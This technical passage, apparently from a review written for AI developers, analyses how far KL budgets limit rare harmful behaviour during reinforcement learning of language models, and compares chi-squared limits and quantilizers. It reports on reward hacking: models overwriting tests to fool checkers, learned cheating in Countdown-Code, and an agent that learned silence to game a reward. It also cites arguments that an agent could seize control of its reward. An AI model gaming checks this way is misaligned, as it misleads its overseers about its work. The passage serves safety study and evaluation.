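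Even a well-placed clip gives a weak guarantee at the budgets developers are likely to use. The limit R√(K/2) reaches the full range R at 2 nats, so beyond that it adds no restriction beyond the clip itself. A bounded reward can also still be exploited, and an exploit that reaches the maximum earns the same reward as an excellent answer. Developers who cite clipping as a safeguard should report where they set the clip and what share of responses reached it at each stage of training. If that share rises steadily, a reviewer should read a sample of those responses to see whether they are good answers or exploits.

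## Can a small KL budget still permit rare harmful behaviour?

Even when rewards have a fixed range, an exploit can do serious harm, as when a coding agent deletes a customer's database to make a test pass. A reviewer needs to know how common such a behaviour could become if the reference model shows it only rarely. A KL budget limits how common it can become, but much less tightly than a reader might expect from the small KL values in a training log.

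### The bound on a single behaviour

Take any behaviour that a reviewer can recognize in a response. Let p be its base rate, the probability that the reference model shows it, and let q be the probability that the trained model shows it. As in the earlier example of flattering and plain responses, sorting responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't can only lower the KL (by the log-sum inequality), so

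KL ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The right-hand side, the two-outcome KL, is zero when q equals p and grows as q rises above p, so a budget of K nats sets a largest possible q. A policy can always reach this maximum by multiplying the probability of every response that shows the behaviour by q/p and every other response's probability by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The two sides are then equal, so KL alone can't give a tighter guarantee.

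Solving for q gives the highest frequency that each budget permits:

| KL budget (nats) | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in a million | Base rate 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |
| *Nats needed to reach 100%* | *6.9* | *13.8* | *20.7* |

A KL budget of 0.1 nats, which would look like almost no drift, can allow a one-in-a-million behaviour to become about 12,000 times as common, a rate of about 1.2%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the behaviour would increase from about 2,500 occurrences a day to about 30 million.

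Statisticians know this bound from work on models whose test data may differ from their training data. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, note that p is the only feature of the behaviour that affects the worst case, which approaches K/log(1/p) for very small p. They also show that a KL limit lets the probability of rare events grow far more than the related limits they study, including one based on chi-squared divergence.

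The approximation is always a little too low. Rearranging the two-outcome formula shows that, for small p, the exact answer lies between

K/log(1/p) and (K + 0.69)/log(1/p)

as long as K is below log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million behaviour and 1 nat, this gives a range of 7.2% to 12.3%. The logarithm explains why the columns of the table differ so little. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer in the reference model, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the 1-nat ceiling only from 9.5% to 5.9%.

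The bound also holds for averages over prompts, with p, q and the KL all averaged in the same way. With an average budget of 1 nat, a model could take a behaviour that the reference model shows one time in a million and show it every time on one prompt in fourteen, while matching the reference model on all the others. If those prompts were the ones about a particular medicine, the overall rate of about 7% would badly understate the danger to people asking about it.

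### What an exploit costs

Setting q to 1 in the formula leaves log(1/p), the KL divergence needed to show the behaviour every time. This matters most for pass/fail checkers. Suppose the reference model fools the checker with probability p, for example by overwriting the tests. Any budget above log(1/p) lets the trained model cheat on every problem and earn a perfect score, which no honest policy can beat. If the reference model cheats once in 3,000 attempts, a budget of about eight nats is enough.

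Even if a KL budget permits an exploit, training may not find or favour it. The exact optimum of the penalized objective changes the odds between two responses only if their rewards differ, and a pass/fail checker gives an honest solution and a successful cheat the same reward. At the optimum, cheats therefore make up the same share of accepted responses to each prompt as in the reference model, whatever the penalty coefficient. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this result as their baseline in *Wrong the Same Way*. If the reference model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and cheats once in a million attempts, cheats make up about five in a million accepted responses.

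This protection fails on hard problems. Suppose the reference model finds an honest solution once in ten million attempts and cheats once in a million. Cheats are then ten times as common as honest solutions, and the optimum preserves that ratio. As β falls, the optimum approaches a model that passes every time and cheats in 91% of its responses.

It also fails when an exploit scores slightly higher than honest answers, which can happen with a graded reward. Suppose the highest reward is 1, and nearly all of the reference model's answers are honest and score 0.8, while a one-in-a-million exploit scores 1. The exploit becomes more common than honest answers once 0.2/β exceeds 13.8, which happens when β is below about 0.014.

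Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and Li and colleagues measured the difference in a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer. For each of 64 multiplication problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability of accepted answers. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all the problems shared one, the final share averaged 16% over ten runs and ranged from 2% to 56%. With the learning rate tripled, the share rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points.

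Training on one problem affects the others because they all share the model's parameters. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer more likely on other problems too, and when the checker rejects it, the update makes it less likely. An exploit that works on every problem can therefore grow faster than its base rate would suggest. A reviewer should ask which accepted mistakes recur across prompts, as well as how often the checker is wrong. The experiment used a tiny model and an invented checker, so its percentages don't carry over to large models.

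### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) criticise reliance on KL limits in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, but they begin with a claim in favour of such limits. They write that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the reference model, a KL penalty ensures that those outcomes "remain very unlikely".

The table contradicts this for any ordinary meaning of "unlikely". Within a budget of 1 nat, a behaviour's probability can rise from one in a million to almost one in ten. For a behaviour to stay below 1% in every model within that budget, its base rate would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁶. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits Hu and Hong (2013) with the general result that keeping an event's probability below a threshold for every distribution within a KL limit is equivalent to keeping it below a lower threshold in the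 reference distribution. Here the lower threshold is too small to verify by sampling.

A weaker version of the claim is true. An outcome that is impossible under the reference model stays impossible under any model with a finite KL from it, as Cohen and colleagues point out later in the paper. Any single long, specific text also remains rare. The high-scoring gibberish that Kwa and colleagues found had a log probability of about −1,340, and a KL budget of 1 nat could raise its frequency to no more than about 0.08%. But most harmful behaviours, such as deleting a database or flattering a user, can be carried out through countless different texts, and p is the total probability of all of them.

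### When the reference model is unsafe

A developer who relies on a KL budget assumes that p is very small for every behaviour that matters. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the reference model was made.

*Countdown-Code* shows that a small flaw in training data can easily undermine the assumption. The researchers collected worked solutions to arithmetic puzzles from o4-mini, a stronger model that sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As is common practice, they kept every solution that passed the tests. The cheating solutions passed too, and made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples kept.

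Models fine-tuned on these examples still cheated at a rate close to zero. Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward then raised the rate above 96% in the worst cases. Without this fine-tuning, six of the eight models tested never learned to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat even after the fine-tuning, so a contaminated reference model doesn't always lead to cheating. If a fine-tuned model that cheated once in 1,000 attempts served as the reference, a 96% cheating rate would require a KL divergence of at least 6.5 nats, which a budget of 8 nats would allow.

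Better filtering could remove such examples, but Cohen and colleagues describe a problem that would remain even if every example showed faultless behaviour, because the reference model only imitates the people who wrote the examples.

Developers want the trained model to stay close to people they trust, but they can only measure its distance from the imitator. KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the trained model can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people, while the trained model is far from the people. Suppose the trusted people never threaten a user, and the imitator does so 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. The KL from the people to the imitator is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A trained model identical to the imitator has zero KL from it but infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes does something they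 never do.

The trained model in this example threatens only 1% of users, so the infinite value does not by itself mean disaster. The danger comes from further training, because with p at 1%, a budget of 1 nat permits threats in up to 36% of responses.

Training favours an imitator that leaves some probability on actions its demonstrators would never take. The imitator learns to predict their actions, and its loss is large if they do something to which it gave almost no probability. In a situation its data don't cover, it can't rule out that they would take such an action. Cohen and colleagues argue that simple behaviours are especially hard to rule out, and that reinforcement learning can then select for them.

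### The theorem about new situations

Their main theorem makes this precise for an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives each one an initial weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. No real computer could do the full calculation.

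Suppose the imitator has watched trusted people act for a long time, and then something unprecedented happens. According to Theorem 1, some policy can earn nearly the maximum possible reward from then on while keeping its total KL from the imitator small. The bound on that KL depends on the length of a few short programs, not on how safely the people behaved.

The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that explains the people's past behaviour.
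2. Write a second program that does the same thing until the new event occurs, and from then on pursues maximum reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, D. These bits have to describe the event, the reward and a search procedure, and specify how much reward to aim for.
4. The event has never occurred, so both programs have made identical predictions. The data can't favour one over the other, and the second keeps at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the first.
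5. This is true for every program, so after the event at least 2⁻ᴰ of the imitator's belief is in reward-maximizing programs.

Switching to reward maximization therefore costs at most D × log 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit. This is the log(1/p) cost of an exploit again, with 2⁻ᴰ as the lowest possible base rate. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. In nats, that makes the bound about twice as loose as the proof allows, but still correct.)

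The model incurs this KL divergence only once, however long it goes on maximizing reward. Until the event, it can copy the imitator exactly and use no KL at all, so measurements taken before then would not reveal the problem. More training data help very little, because although they rule out events that have already happened, the simplest event still to come remains easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

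How worrying this is depends on D, which the paper doesn't calculate. If D were 20 bits, the switch would use about 14 nats of the KL budget. At 1,000 bits it would use up to 693 nats. Even that may be a weak safeguard, because the theorem covers the model's whole lifetime, and an agent allowed 5 nats per response has that much after 139 responses. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, so neither figure is a prediction.

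The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it or that high reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues take the claim about danger from earlier work, including arguments that a capable agent could get the most reward by seizing control of how people award it. A neural network is also not Solomonoff induction. They cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well partly because they are also biased toward short programs, but they accept that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

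### The silent teacher

To test whether any of this happens in practice, the team trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with no chat training, played the student and served as the reference model. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received that rating as a reward between 0 and 1. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

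The team first tried an ordinary KL penalty but couldn't find a workable coefficient. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was too strong for the agent to learn anything. They then built a KL budget into the model. Before each token, the network set the fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's proposed distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount. The budget rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats per episode.

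With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty message tends to get an empty reply, which the classifier rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many of them fit into an episode, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or make silence reliable, but it still used almost all of that budget making empty messages more likely.

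Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. The proof of Theorem 1 follows the same pattern, in which switching to a simple behaviour uses some of the KL budget at first and continuing it uses very little more.

The team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

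| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The judge is weak by current standards, but the transcripts leave little doubt about which teacher is worse.

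Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. If the agent always shows a behaviour at 10 nats, Mixtral must show it with a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They didn't check this guess against the training data, and the 10-nat agent was not always silent. But the guess fits the theory that imitators give too much probability to simple behaviours.

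The most practical result comes from training the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL per token. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent more often, whereas both should have become more like Mixtral if KL per token determined behaviour. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the second permits a switch that would exceed the first. Developers who set a limit per token should therefore multiply it by the longest episode they expect, and justify the total.

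The experiment had only seven training runs, and the team discarded one because the agent had learned too little. The outcome was a teacher being rude, which is not catastrophic. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximizes reward, but silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

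Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model instead of the measure of drift. Their alternative keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behaviour. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any explanation in the set gives. Suppose two explanations remain:

| | Reply | Refer to a colleague | Delete the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
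| Explanation B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 10% | 0% |

The cautious probabilities add up to 70%. In the remaining 30% of cases the imitator doesn't act and asks a person what to do.

If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators would. Any model within K nats of the imitator is then also within K nats of the demonstrators, a guarantee that ordinary imitation lacks. Developers can choose a setting that makes the true explanation as likely as they want to stay in the set forever. Cohen and other collaborators showed earlier that the chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time.

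Nobody can yet build this imitator for language. Its definition again includes all computable explanations, and no known method approximates it with a practical amount of computation. Developers could train several models and take the lowest probability among them, but the guarantee fails if all of them make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation.

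Even a KL budget measured against the demonstrators' exact behaviour would rule out only the harmful actions they never take. If they take a harmful action once in a million times, a budget of 1 nat still lets the model take it up to 9.5% of the time.

A small KL budget also limits capability. In the comments on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. In another comment, a reader doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward, since both have to extrapolate from past cases, and added that normal behaviour is not necessarily safe. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such limit could hold back a superhuman system, and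 they aim for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe.

### Measuring base rates

A developer who can't make the reference model provably safe can try to measure p. Ordinary sampling usually misses very rare behaviour, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. If a million sampled responses include no harmful ones, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below about three in a million. If p were at that limit, a budget of 1 nat would still permit the behaviour about 10% of the time.

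Several newer methods need far fewer samples. Liu and colleagues' method has the model write many responses in parallel and pauses it at intervals. At each pause, it copies unfinished responses from rare groups that look likely to end in the harmful behaviour, drops some from common groups, and adjusts the responses' weights to keep the total probability the same. The estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, but good groups make it more precise. The researchers form the groups from the model's internal activations, which an outside reviewer may not have.

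Other methods sample from a modified model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights until the rare event becomes common, then weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events with probabilities below one in ten million, the rarest group, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the compute used to alter the model. They used small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates took so many samples.

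*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same correction to harmful answers, using a version of the model steered towards harm through its activations. Yang and colleagues report that this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, but that it requires examples of the harmful output to begin with.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to the much larger number of queries in deployment. It fits a straight line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test, so the forecast is sensitive to which queries happened to be included.

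These estimates are rough but precise enough for the bound. In tests on the smaller model with events rarer than one in ten million, Yang and colleagues' estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth 95% of the time, averaged over events. A factor of 16 changes log(1/p) by only 2.8 nats. For a validator, knowing that an exploit's base rate is around one in a hundred million is nearly as useful as knowing the exact figure.

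A harder problem is that each of these methods needs a definition of the behaviour and a way to recognize it, so none can give the base rate of an exploit that nobody has thought of. Red-teaming, in which people or other models search for failures, can uncover such exploits, but as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, finding one failure doesn't show how probable it is. The estimates also apply only to the prompts that researchers test, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns situations that haven't occurred yet. A measured base rate can therefore show that a budget is too loose for a known exploit, but not that it is tight enough for every exploit.

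## Do other limits give stronger guarantees than KL?

A KL budget lets rare behaviour grow so much because KL divergence uses only the logarithm of each change in probability. A response that becomes a million times as likely has a log ratio of only 13.8. Stricter limits use the ratio itself. Let w be the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. KL divergence is the average of log w over the trained model's responses. Chi-squared divergence is the average of w over the same responses, minus 1. A ratio cap sets a maximum w for every response.

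KL is never more than log(1 + chi-squared), and 1 + chi-squared is never more than the largest ratio. The table uses these bounds to match the limits, so that each of the first three guarantees a KL of at most 1 nat and each of the last three guarantees a KL of at most 10 nats. Each entry is the highest frequency a behaviour can reach.

| Limit | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in a million | Base rate 1 in a billion |
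|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Chi-squared of 1.72 | 4.2% | 0.13% | 0.0041% |
| Ratio cap of 2.72 | 0.27% | 0.00027% | 0.00000027% |
| KL of 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |
| Chi-squared of 22,025 | 100% | 15% | 0.47% |
| Ratio cap of 22,026 | 100% | 2.2% | 0.0022% |

When a behaviour's base rate drops from one in a million to one in a billion, the ceiling on how common it can become falls a thousandfold under a ratio cap and about 32-fold under a chi-squared limit, but by less than half under KL. Some other measures of drift, such as total variation, are weaker still. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets any behaviour become ten percentage points more common, however rare it was. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies the general family that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation.

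### Capping the ratio

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around a ratio cap in her 2016 paper on "quantilizers". MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its winnings on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from the top share of the reference model's outputs, ranked by the proxy. With a share of 1%, no response becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, this gives

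average cost under the quantilizer ≤ 100 × average cost under the reference model

because each term in the average grows by a factor of at most 100. The inequality holds for harms that nobody has defined, and it needs no assumption about tails. A reviewer who believes that the reference model would be acceptable even if it did 100 times as much harm can accept the quantilizer too.

Best-of-n also has a ratio cap. It can return a response only if one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times the response's base rate. At n = 60,000, the KL is about 10 nats, and a behaviour with a base rate of one in a million can appear in at most 6% of outputs, even if the proxy scores it above everything else. A reviewer who knew only the KL would have to allow for up to 76%. Developers who use best-of-n should report n, because the KL alone gives a much weaker guarantee.

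Both methods work with any language model that developers can sample from. To run a quantilizer with a cap of 100, they can draw 1,000 responses, keep the ten with the highest proxy scores and return one of the ten at random. An exact quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward of any policy within the cap, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring responses by the full factor of 100. Its advantage over best-of-n is small, though. If scores are Gaussian, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while best-of-100 averages 2.51 and uses 100 samples instead of 1,000.

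Building such a cap into a model's weights is harder. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A reviewer can still test a trained model for large ratios. If the reviewer samples 30,000 of its responses, computes w for each from the two models' log-probabilities, and finds none above some value R, they can be 95% confident that responses with larger ratios make up less than 0.01% of the output. If so, any behaviour's frequency on the prompts tested is at most R times its base rate, plus 0.01%. The test is informative only if R is modest, and when log w averages 10 nats, a typical ratio is about 22,000.

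The cap restricts good responses as much as bad ones. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a cap of 100 allows at most one success in 10,000. The LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* accepts this limit in exchange for safety, and notes that developers can raise or lower the share depending on how much risk they will tolerate.

When an agent acts over many steps, the caps for each step multiply. An agent that picks the better of two candidate actions at each of 40 steps has a cap of 2 per step but about 1.1 trillion for the whole episode. To keep the whole episode under a cap of 100, developers would have to rank complete attempts instead of single actions. They can do this in a simulation, but not when each attempt sends real emails or spends real money.

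### The chi-squared bound

Chi-squared divergence gives a guarantee for any quantity with a finite variance. Let f be that quantity, such as true reward, and let μ be its average under the reference model. The average of w under the reference model is 1, so

change in the average of f = average of (w − 1)(f − μ) under the reference model

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this average is at most the average of (w − 1)² times the average of (f − μ)². The average of (w − 1)² under the reference model is another way to write the chi-squared divergence, and the average of (f − μ)² is the variance of f. Therefore

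|change in the average of f| ≤ √(chi-squared × variance of f under the reference model)

The square-root law for KL requires the average of exp(t × reward) to be finite, which rules out heavy tails. The chi-squared bound requires only a finite variance. In the earlier Pareto example, the policy that gained 15 points of proxy reward with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about one million. Under a chi-squared limit of 1, no policy could gain more than 0.87 points.

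The chi-squared bound still fails when the tails are very heavy. If the share of scores above x falls as x⁻¹·⁵, the variance is infinite, and the construction that worked against KL also works against chi-squared.

A chi-squared limit low enough to be useful allows little optimization. When all scores differ, best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so a limit of 1 permits best-of-3 but not best-of-4. For the KL-penalized optimum with a Gaussian proxy, chi-squared is exp(2 × KL) − 1. At a KL of 8 nats, chi-squared is about 8.9 million, so the bound allows any quantity to move by almost 3,000 standard deviations.

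Chi-squared is also hard to measure at that level. Developers can compute w for each sampled response, but a few very large ratios dominate the average. In the Gaussian case at 8 nats, half of the chi-squared divergence comes from responses that make up about 3 in 100,000 of the trained model's output. An average over a few thousand samples would nearly always be too low, and underestimating is the dangerous error for a safety limit. Long episodes make this worse because 1 + chi-squared multiplies across responses, so forty responses with a chi-squared of 0.1 each have a combined chi-squared of about 44.

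### When preference data cover few responses

Chi-squared also tells a reviewer how well a reward model's measured accuracy carries over to a new policy. By the same inequality,

average size of the reward error under the trained model ≤ √((1 + chi-squared) × mean squared error under the reference model)

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this result to build a training method intended to reduce overoptimization in methods such as DPO. The paper defines chi-squared with an extra factor of one half, so its values are half the ones here.

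Huang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of KL with a small example. Suppose the reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other responses each appear once in 2,000 times, and one is worth 1 and the other nothing. All remaining responses are worthless. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that the data include neither of the two rare responses. Training then has no evidence about which one is good and may overrate the worthless one. If it does, the KL-penalized optimum at a penalty coefficient of β = 0.072 gives the overrated response about half the time. With the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose, at the same β, that response appears 0.4% of the time. A larger β would make the KL-penalized policy give the overrated response less often, but would also keep more of the other worthless responses. Even with the best β for each method, DPO's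 shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly than that of their method as data grow.

Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO. They replace the implied reward, β log w, with

β(w + log w)

and clip large differences between the two responses in a pair. If a response deserves 10β more reward than one whose probability has not changed, DPO makes it about 22,000 times as likely as before. The new formula makes it about nine times as likely. The w term comes from a chi-squared penalty. The log w term comes from a KL penalty, which stops probabilities from falling to exactly zero and so keeps the formula valid.

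In return, Huang and colleagues prove that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy it is measured against. With a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times √(C/number of preference comparisons), apart from a term for the number of candidate policies. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, even when the data cover a good policy well.

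A validator couldn't compute a number from this guarantee. Its constant grows as exp(2 × the range of true reward), which is about 22,000 for a range of 5. The best β depends on C, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose β from data. The proof also assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the ideal policy.

They tested the method by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline, and the table gives the average win rates over three runs.

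| β | Passes through the data | New method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference in quality is within the noise. The new method's benefit is that it tolerates a badly chosen β or too much training. Part of that tolerance comes from a stronger penalty, since the same β kept the new method much closer to the reference model in KL. Training still needs a stopping point, because at β = 0.05 the new method's win rate dropped from two passes to four.

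### How good does the proxy have to be?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect chi-squared to the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the reference model. A reviewer can estimate r before training. They count a score as a proxy only if r is positive, and they define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy in a way that leaves true reward lower than the reference model's.

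Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference model. The proxy then equals r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × (remainder), where the remainder has a variance of 1 and no correlation with true reward. By the chi-squared bound, training can raise the average remainder by at most √chi-squared. Rearranging gives their main theorem:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r

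Developers would maximize the right-hand side by training on the proxy reward minus σ√(1 − r²) × √chi-squared, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference model. Unlike β, this coefficient has a justification. If the proxy's correlation r is 0.8, the coefficient is 0.6σ, and a reviewer can check both r and σ.

When the right-hand side is above zero, true reward must have improved. Whether that happens depends on how much proxy reward the policy gets for its chi-squared divergence. For the KL-penalized optimum with a Gaussian proxy, the requirement works out as follows:

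| KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | Correlation needed to guarantee improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45σ | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1σ | 0.65 |
| 2 | 54 | 2σ | 0.96 |
| 8 | 8.9 million | 4σ | above 0.999999 |

True reward often rises at several nats of KL even with much worse proxies than these, so the guarantee is very conservative. It can certify a small amount of optimization but not a typical training run.

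In the earlier example with fabricated sources, the correlation is 0.82. At β = 1, chi-squared is 0.44 and the theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.11, compared with an actual rise of 0.13. At β = 0.5, chi-squared rises to 23.4 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.43, close to the actual loss of 0.40. The square-root law for KL allowed a loss of about 2.0.

However, these figures depend on knowing that the reference model fabricates an answer once in 1,000 responses. Most samples of 500 responses would contain no fabricated answer. In those samples, proxy and true reward would agree perfectly, so the measured correlation would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero. A reviewer should ask how the estimate of r would change if the sample had missed a rare, badly overrated response.

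Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as unknown and train against the worst one that has correlation r with the proxy. In the same units, their bound is

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − (proxy gain)²)

The newer bound is never lower than the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues, and in the fabricated-sources example it equals the actual change at both values of β. But both bounds are above zero exactly when proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × chi-squared), so the newer one gives a better estimate of the guaranteed gain without certifying any more policies as improvements.

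### Where an agent ends up

For an agent that takes many steps, the theorem applies to the occupancy measure, which is how often the agent is in each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the choice of action in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit of that kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their example is a simulated insulin pump whose proxy includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

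They trained policies in five settings with known true rewards. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards high average speed, which self-driving cars can raise by blocking on-ramps. The pandemic proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. The chatbot setting uses a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

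| Setting | Reference policy | No limit | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |
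| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Replacing KL with chi-squared on actions never changed the results by more than the variation between runs. Limiting occupancy instead of actions made a much larger difference, most of all for glucose, where limits on actions brought no improvement over the reference policy. These results are best cases because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. But chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters more to a developer who can't see the true reward.

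For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of limit are the same, and developers can compute the ratios from log-probabilities. The limits differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools. A KL budget for the whole episode then helps, because no situation can become common without using up some of the budget, but a limit on the average KL per step does not.

Estimating occupancy ratios requires training an extra network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original method updated the discriminator too few times. The resulting policies still reached situations that the reference policy never visits, which both theorems exclude. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward. The estimates improve slowly with more data. The proven error bound scales with the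 inverse fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

Their own method had better worst-case reward than the original, as expected since it optimizes for that, and was competitive on true reward. They had no principled way to set r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return in each environment. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A validator should object to choosing r this way, because r is a claim about the proxy that human ratings could contradict.

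### Ensembles and flatter optima

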